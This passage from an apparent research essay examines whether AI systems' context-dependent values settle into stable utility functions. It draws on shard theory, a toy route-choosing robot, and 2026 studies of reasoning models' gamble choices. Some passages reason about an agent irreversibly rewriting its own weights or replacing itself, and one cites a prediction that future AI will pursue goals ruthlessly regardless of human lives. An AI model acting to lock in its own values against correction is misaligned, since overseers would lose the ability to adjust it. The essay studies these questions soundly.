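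Reinforcement learning does not necessarily avoid these problems. Its reward function specifies an objective explicitly, as *Math for AI safety* notes, but a trained agent need not adopt that objective. Pope makes this point about GPT-4, whose goal is not to minimise the prediction error it was trained on. The mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese is another example, since only the cheese earned a reward.

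### Where competing values might settle

In the AXRP interview, Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory with Pope, discusses whether superhuman AI will resemble "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a mixture of desires that different contexts activate. He thinks many minds with such a mixture will eventually settle into maximising expected utility. He gives the example of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with less of both. Given time and the ability to change themselves, the dog and diamond shards would favour a way of deciding that stopped them from interfering with each other.

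Turner considers this a fairly mild claim. The shards would adopt a utility function to weigh trade-offs in the situations they expect to face, not as a target to pursue everywhere. They would reject any function whose results they could foresee disliking, and would spend little effort on becoming consistent in situations they don't expect to face.

The robot's choice among A, B and G illustrates both Turner's argument and a difficulty with it. The table shows the average total over the two kinds of day under each of the robot's two sets of weights.

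| Policy | Routes taken | Average at w = 0.7 | Average at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the weight follow the message | A and B | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fix the weight at 0.7 | A | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Fix the weight at 0.5 | G | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fix the weight at 0.4 | B | 5.8 | 7.6 |

A fixed weight of 0.5 ranks above shifting under both sets of weights, as Turner's argument predicts. But under each set, making that set permanent ranks higher still. If the robot first reflects on a travel-times day and can rewrite its weights irreversibly, it will fix them at 0.7. One critic raises this problem for any agent that uses different utility functions in different cases, since the agent always has a reason to make the function it is currently using permanent. If the robot could undo the change, it would do so on the next accident-records day, and it would have more reason under either set of weights to accept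 the compromise of 0.5.

Another critic expects the outcome to reflect mainly the values most closely tied to planning, because those are active when the agent reflects. The agent would then plan around an urge to eat ice cream on sight rather than preserve it. On a third view, deliberate reasoning can override the contest among values entirely, as when an argument leads someone to abandon a lifelong habit. This view's proponent suggests that a general planner treats its urges as clues to what it wants. The planner might trace alertness to noises in a forest at night back to a goal of avoiding predators, and that back to avoiding death, and continue until it has a single overall goal.

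Turner doubts that the planner would end up in charge, since shards that had become more general could direct its planning towards their own goals. Planning and judging plans may also be learned and context-dependent, in which case reasoning about values wouldn't remove the influence of context. The example of people who change their minds supports only part of the third view. It shows that reasoning can overrule a habit, but few people end up with a single goal.

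Pope describes reflection as more selective. People endorse some parts of their own planning more than others, partly because of feedback from other people and partly because they judge some of their preferences by others. Someone who is better at Python than at JavaScript may not mind a pill that reverses that, but will want to go on being a good person. By the same reasoning, an agent might fix the weights it cared about and let the others vary.

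*Foom & Doom 2* predicts a much more single-minded outcome. It argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly, without caring whether people live or die. Evidence from today's language models can do little to confirm or refute this prediction, because it is about a kind of AI that the post expects to differ from present systems.

### Does reasoning make choices more stable?

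The best evidence that they do comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which asked 20 language models to choose between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost the same way whichever gamble came first, while the order strongly affected conversational models. The choices of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected winnings, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

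Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to maximising expected winnings, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back, so asking a model to explain itself was not a substitute for that training. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, every leading model moved away from maximising, though the reasoning models among them moved only moderately. Most of the smaller open reasoning models changed sharply.

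Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to whether gambles involved gains or losses, but their measure doesn't test for a fixed utility function. They counted a model as consistent if it switched gambles when gains became losses, as an agent that maximised expected winnings would. A cautious agent with one fixed utility function might take the safer gamble both times and be counted as inconsistent.

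Gambles also have an expected value that a model can calculate, so reasoning may make the answers stable by replacing judgement with arithmetic, without changing the weights on competing values. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, reasoning before answering mostly increased the position bias.

Other studies are mixed too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing outcomes as losses instead of gains changed the advice of all seven models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model. The average shift stayed at 0.363 on the paper's scale when the researchers reworded the prompts in a conversational style. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories had no significant effect on the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. However, the paper concludes that reasoning doesn't alter a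 model's vulnerability to such stories, so this result isn't evidence that reasoning made the two models stable.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between sooner and later rewards, then swapped the order of the options. For several families of models, the choice stayed the same less than half the time when the time horizon was between one and five years. Prompts that emphasised long-term thinking had very different effects across families, so telling a model how to think doesn't reliably lead it to one set of weights. The values inferred from a model's long answers can also differ from those inferred from its short ones. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the two and found that their agreement depended on how many arguments the long answer contained.

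In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that more capable models do not automatically become more consistent. They split a model's error into squared bias, which comes from consistently making the same mistake, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. They measure incoherence as variance's share of total error. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

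Models made more incoherent errors when they reasoned for longer. This held even across attempts at the same question, where long and short reasoning had similar accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases, and averaging several attempts reduced it more. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

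Hägele and colleagues measured errors on tasks with a definite target, not preferences. Variation between attempts can also occur without a shift in weights. For example, a softmax robot's choices between A and B vary as much as possible when its weight stays at 0.5.

### What an agent could do about its own weights

A reflective agent could commit to a rule, such as using a fixed weight of 0.5 or never accepting anything worse than an option it has turned down. The second rule requires the agent to remember past offers, and either rule may require it to resist what it currently prefers. The agent could also replace itself with a more consistent successor, but the successor might act against the agent's preferences. If the robot's preferences among A, B and M form a cycle, a successor with a consistent ranking must lack at least one of those preferences, so it might pay for a swap that the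 robot would have paid to avoid.

The agent could instead avoid the contexts that shift its weights, much as people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to acquire the craving. The robot could ask for every message in the same format, which would stop the wording from affecting it. But if the dispatcher's order still indicated ice, the robot would lose the 0.6 points per trip it gained from this clue.

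An agent that reflects on its weights could also endorse the way they vary. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that a language model can be justified in violating each of them. They propose treating consistency as a norm that moral or contextual reasons can override, provided the model makes those reasons clear. A robot could meet this standard if it gave safety more weight on ice, but not if it did so because of the order of a list, unless the order carried relevant information.

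Even an arbitrary shift in weights may do no harm. If A and B are the only routes, the robot averages 7.0 under both sets of weights by changing its weight with the message, and no other policy scores higher under both. If route G is also available, a fixed weight of 0.5 scores higher under both, so the robot has a reason to stop shifting.
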